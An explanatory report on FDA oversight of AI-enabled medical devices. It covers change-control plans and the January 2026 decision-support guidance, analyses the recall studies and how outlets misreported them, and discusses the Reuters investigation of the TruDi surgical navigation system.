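The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, have used a plan to update it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the retrained version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, and that the company also compared the two versions in subgroups of patients. A plan doesn't let software keep learning unsupervised or take on a new medical purpose.

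Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that public records for 72% of the plans included all four elements. The modification list was the most common, at 90%, and the impact assessment the least, at 72%. An element missing from the public record may still be in the company's confidential application.

The 5.4% could have several explanations, so it doesn't prove that the FDA's rules are too burdensome. Writing a plan may be difficult, and Dabek and colleagues suspect "unidentified barriers", though they also found the process generally accessible to companies with different levels of experience. The FDA didn't issue final guidance on the plans until December 2024, and many of the 794 devices went through review before then. Some companies may not intend to retrain their software, since, as Afdideh and colleagues note, AI devices are generally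 locked after authorization. And if ordinary applications were very burdensome, more companies would probably want a plan that spares them the next one. Researchers can't tell from FDA records which explanation is right, so they would have to ask the companies.

### The January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support software, and on 29 January it replaced that version with another. These revisions included some of the changes Gottlieb wanted.

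| Software | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one specific treatment | Device | FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Estimates the risk of future heart problems from well-accepted inputs | Device | FDA won't enforce device rules, unless the prediction covers only the next 24 hours |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device | Device |
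| Analyzes a scan | Device | Device |

The leniency in the first two rows also depends on the other conditions of the exemption, including that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA still reads the law as denying the exemption to software that gives a single specific answer, but chooses not to enforce this. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency can withdraw this discretion whenever it sees a need. It might then have to impose rules on an industry that had grown up without them, as Gottlieb described with stem cell clinics.

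The FDA moved partway toward Gottlieb's position on tools that combine many sources. Software may now suggest a single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and lab results if the alternatives are highly improbable, but not if it also analyzes images or waveforms. The agency didn't accept his view that it should ignore how clinicians use the information. It still cites automation bias and treats software for urgent decisions as a device. It also didn't add the checks in real clinics that Gottlieb wanted in return for less review.

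Covington says that the guidance isn't a fundamental shift toward deregulation, and Cooley calls it incremental. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, are more worried. They expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics without the FDA approval they would probably have needed under the old policy. Both readings are possible because the guidance barely mentions AI and, as Covington notes, doesn't explain how the conditions apply to a chatbot for doctors. A text-only version of Microsoft's system might qualify for leniency in an outpatient clinic if doctors could follow its reasoning, but probably not in an emergency department.

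There is no good evidence that Gottlieb's essays caused the change. The FDA's new guidance doesn't cite them, and when Craven asked the agency about the 2025 essay, a spokesperson had no information to share. Others had also made similar complaints earlier. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, had petitioned the FDA by February 2023 to withdraw the 2022 guidance. Senator Bill Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate health committee, criticized it in April 2024, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The Trump administration had also promised to deregulate AI, and National Law Review links the new guidance to that promise. Gottlieb was a prominent advocate and his 2025 essay may have helped, but the documents show only that it was published before the new guidance.

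In his June 2026 essay, which is about the FDA's leadership and not the January guidance, Gottlieb argued that the agency should publish drafts, take comments and revise the drafts, so that its policies outlast a change of government. But the FDA issued the January guidance without first asking for public comment. Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced it, resigned in May.

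## What recalls show, and how the recall study has been used

Gottlieb and his critics disagree about whether the FDA should examine AI devices most closely before or after they go on sale. If devices without reported clinical validation fail more often in hospitals, the case for testing them before sale is much stronger. Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in the FDA's recall records, and their August 2025 research letter drew wide coverage, some of it badly wrong.

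### The recall letter

In November 2024 Lee's group matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database. They used the public decision summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported validation, those tested on retrospective data, and those tested in a prospective trial. They also recorded whether each manufacturer was publicly traded.

Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%). The group counted each pairing of an FDA recall number with a device as one recall event, which gave 182 events. One device can therefore have many events, and one fault that affects several listed devices can count several times. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to functions that were slow or stopped working. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards. At the end of the study, 108 events were unresolved, 20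 of them after more than three years.

The group then used logistic regression, which estimates how several characteristics relate to a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a device had ever been recalled. The model included validation, type of company, medical specialty and whether the device was cleared in 2020 or later. The odds ratio for recall was 2.8 for devices with no reported validation and 5.9 for devices from public companies.

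The odds of a recall are the number of devices with a recall divided by the number without one. As an invented example, suppose 3 of every 100 validated devices have a recall. Their odds are 3 to 97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.8 gives 0.087, equivalent to about 8 devices in every 100. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

The 95% confidence interval for each estimate, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 1.6 to 4.7 for missing validation and from 2.4 to 14.6 for public companies. Neither range includes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the intervals don't account for any other differences between the unvalidated devices and the rest that the model left out.

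Dai went further than the letter in an interview with MedTech Dive. He said the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials, and called this one of the most important drivers of the recalls. But the vast majority of all AI devices haven't gone through clinical trials, so the same would be true of recalled devices even if trials had no effect on recalls. The letter also omits how many of the 950 devices had no reported validation, so readers can't calculate the recall rates for devices with and without it.

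### What the 43% figure means

The letter's most quoted result is that 79 of the 182 recall events (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance. But the group's analysis of the time to each device's first recall shows that only 3.4% of devices, or about 32 of the 950, had a recall in their first year.

An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Of 100 devices, three are recalled in their first year, one of them five times and the other two once each, which makes seven recalls. Three other devices are each recalled three times in later years, which adds nine. Seven of the 16 recalls (44%) come in the first year, but 97 of the 100 devices have no recall that year.

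The 43.4% also exaggerates how early the problems come, because many of the devices on the list were new, and new devices can only have early recalls. If the FDA cleared a device in June 2024, any recall that Lee's group found in November had to fall within its first six months. The analysis of first recalls corrects for this by counting each device only for as long as it had been on the market, and it still shows some early clustering. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that.

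It is much less clear that AI devices are unusual in how soon they are recalled. Lee and colleagues wrote that the first-year share was "approximately double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices", citing *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021). That study took 28,246 devices that received 510(k) clearance from 2008 to 2017 and followed them until the end of 2019. Its text gives no first-year share of recalls, so Lee's group may have estimated one from the graphs. The counting rules also differ. Dubin and colleagues counted recalls of a device on the same date as one, and they followed every device for at least two years. These differences make the comparison with Lee's 43.4% unreliable.

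AI devices look better than others when compared by the share recalled. In Dubin's study, companies recalled 10.7% of all 510(k) devices and 16.1% of radiology devices, the category that includes most AI products. Parikh's group found recalls for 40 of their 691 AI devices (5.8%) and noted that this was below the rates for other 510(k) devices. AI devices could be recalled both less often than usual, as one paper in the journal reports, and sooner, as another reports.

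Part of the gap is due to the AI devices' shorter time on the market. After nine years, about 9% of the devices in Lee's study had been recalled, compared with 12.6% of the 510(k) devices in Dubin's. Few AI devices are old enough to contribute to the nine-year figure, but it doesn't suggest that companies recall AI devices more often than others.

### What went wrong with the recalled devices

Parikh's group gave reasons for each device's recalls, so readers can consider whether clinical validation would have helped. They attributed 85 of the 113 recalls in their study to software and 26 to physical or patient-related harms.

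Some of the faults had nothing to do with AI. Lubricating grease in two devices could leave dots or lines on head scans. A probe's handle could crack, and one scanner was loud enough to risk damaging patients' hearing. Testing an algorithm's accuracy on stored scans would not have found these problems.

Even the software faults were often ordinary. One program could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans, and two systems failed to start promptly. One device's low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment, does resemble the critics' concern. So do a few other entries, such as incorrect measurements, but the short descriptions don't show whether the AI was responsible. It is also unclear whether AI caused the 109 "diagnostic or measurement errors" in Lee's study. In Parikh's list, some false results came from badly made chemical probes.

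The recalls are also concentrated in a few devices. One device, apparently used in radiotherapy, had 27 of the 113 recalls, and five devices together had 61. Lee's odds ratios avoid this problem because they count each device once, but it does affect the letter's figures for average recalls per device. Recalled devices without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those with retrospective validation and 2.0 for those with prospective validation. The standard deviation in the first group was 5.1, larger than the average, so a few devices with many recalls may account for much of the difference.

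### Is hardware the real explanation?

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, separated software from hardware, which Lee's model had not done. Of the 903 AI devices they studied, companies had recalled 43 by the end of August 2024.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
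| Documents stated that there was no clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Documents unclear | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Hardware with AI software | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The first three rows seem to support Lee's group. Devices without a reported study had recalls almost three times as often as the others, which is close to the letter's result. But the gap between hardware and software is twice as large, and it could by itself produce the gap between unvalidated and validated devices. For example, companies might recall 12% of hardware devices and 2% of software, regardless of validation. If half of the unvalidated devices and a tenth of the validated ones contain hardware, their recall rates will be 7% and 3%. This split of hardware between the groups is invented, but it would roughly fit the real total of 239 hardware devices.

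Ren and colleagues used a model that accounted for hardware and many other characteristics to estimate hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups. Hardware devices had a hazard ratio of 4.45. Devices with unclear information about clinical studies had a ratio of only 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in that range, which includes 1, or no effect. The paper still lists missing information as a risk factor because it required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, which is a loose standard for a headline finding.

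However, the model may also understate a real effect. It adjusted for reports of problems with each device, including safety notices that manufacturers issued in Europe. If poor testing leads to faults, and faults lead first to reports and then to recalls, adjusting for the reports removes some of the effect being studied. A European safety notice may announce the same correction that the FDA records as a recall. The method also shrinks weak effects toward zero to avoid false alarms with so few recalls.

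The paper also has some indirect evidence for the critics. Companies recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in conditions unlike those in which its maker developed it. A prospective study in ordinary clinics could reveal these problems, but a test on stored scans probably couldn't.

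Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Ren's group took its list of devices from Windecker and colleagues, and Windecker is one of Ren's coauthors. Lee's and Parikh's groups started from earlier or later versions of the same FDA list. All three studies therefore count many of the same recalls.

Hardware might also help explain why public companies made 53.2% of the devices in the letter but had 91.8% of the recall events. Dai told Healthcare Brew that this surprised the group, who had expected public companies to manage risk better. The letter suggests that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. But large public companies such as Siemens and GE also make scanners, and a widely sold product has more customers who could notice a fault. Lee's model included neither hardware nor the number of units in use.

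Recalls also have a broader problem as a measure of the value of evidence. In Dubin's study, devices with premarket approval, the route that requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices. This isn't evidence that trials make devices fail, because devices on this route are riskier and the FDA watches them more closely. A recall can also be anything from a quick software update to removal from the market, and Lee's letter doesn't separate the serious ones. Only six of the 3,565 radiology devices with 510(k) clearance in Dubin's study had a recall in the FDA's most serious class.

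Devices without reported validation have more recalls, but nobody has shown that the lack of validation is the cause. A better test would compare software products that do the same job, count only recalls for wrong results, and adjust for how many hospitals use each product. Only 14 of Ren's 664 software-only products were recalled, which may be too few for such a test yet.

### From the letter to the headlines

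In the first official response, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew that the department "is not able to confirm" the letter's numbers. The department didn't identify an error. Ren's group found fewer recalled devices on a similar list than Lee's group did, 43 compared with 60. Lee's group searched almost three months later, which may account for some of the difference.

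The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* advised health care leaders to pay closer attention to validation. This is sensible even if validation has no effect on recalls, because a hospital needs to know whether a product works on patients like its own. But the association wrongly gave 53% as public companies' share of recalls, when it is their share of devices. Healthcare Brew wrongly attributed the same number to private companies.

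Other outlets confused recall events with devices. Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data* reported that unvalidated devices were almost twice as likely to be recalled. The "almost twice" seems to come from the average number of recalls among devices that had at least one. TechTarget described the 43.4% as about double the "recall rate" for all 510(k) devices.

The worst version appeared in Gizmodo's *The Last 'Person' You Want Handling Your Surgery Is a Hallucinating Robot*, which said 43% of AI devices had problems bad enough to take them off the market in less than a year. That would be more than 400 of the 950 devices. About 32 had any recall in the first year, and many recalls don't remove a product from sale. Lee and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion, since they called a share of recall events a "rate" and compared it with a figure that is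 hard to find in the source they cite.

### The TruDi investigation

Gizmodo was summarizing Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a February 2026 investigation that also cited the letter. The investigation's main case was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to the system in 2021.

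In the three years or so before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, and one of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

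Acclarent has denied the allegations in both lawsuits and told the courts that it distributed the system but didn't design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the AI and any alleged injury. Reuters couldn't verify the lawsuits' claims.

The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it's weak evidence of a fault in the AI. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations before and after 2021, so wider use could explain some of the increase. Acclarent described the AI as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. If the system shows an instrument in the wrong place, the fault might be in its tracking rather than in the AI.

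Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's AI list between 2021 and October 2025. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. As with the recalls, problems with AI devices often don't come from the AI, though reports can be too vague to tell.

The investigation's evidence on staffing may matter more for policy. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that a unit specializing in AI and imaging had lost about 15 of its 40 staff in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any others. Heavier workloads would make it harder to meet the critics' demand for more review before sale, but Gottlieb's alternative also needs staff to check how products perform in clinics.

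### Has the letter changed policy?

There is little sign so far that the letter has influenced the FDA. On 30 September 2025, less than six weeks after it appeared, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, the agency's main concern was whether devices stay safe and effective throughout their life cycle. The request was about gradual changes in performance, which recalls are bad at detecting, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

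The American Hospital Association answered that request in *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The association had recommended the recall study to its readers in September, but the only source it cited in its December letter was the FDA's device list. It also asked the agency to explore letting companies submit fewer 510(k) applications if they provide detailed plans for monitoring devices after sale, which is closer to Gottlieb's position than to Lee's.

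The National Center for Health Research, a think tank, had an even better opportunity to cite the recall letter when it opposed Harrison.ai's petition to exempt some radiology software from review. *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) cites 16 sources, including Windecker's study of the 903 devices, but not the letter. The FDA denied the petition partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Lee's group would probably agree with that reasoning, but the agency could easily have reached the same conclusion from its own experience.

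No bill or congressional hearing appears to have relied on the letter either. The Bipartisan Policy Center did use a recall figure from the journal in its guide for policymakers, so the research has at least reached people who write laws. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, and some of them may cite the letter. A citation would show that a commenter found the letter useful in an argument, but the FDA would still have to decide whether to act on it.
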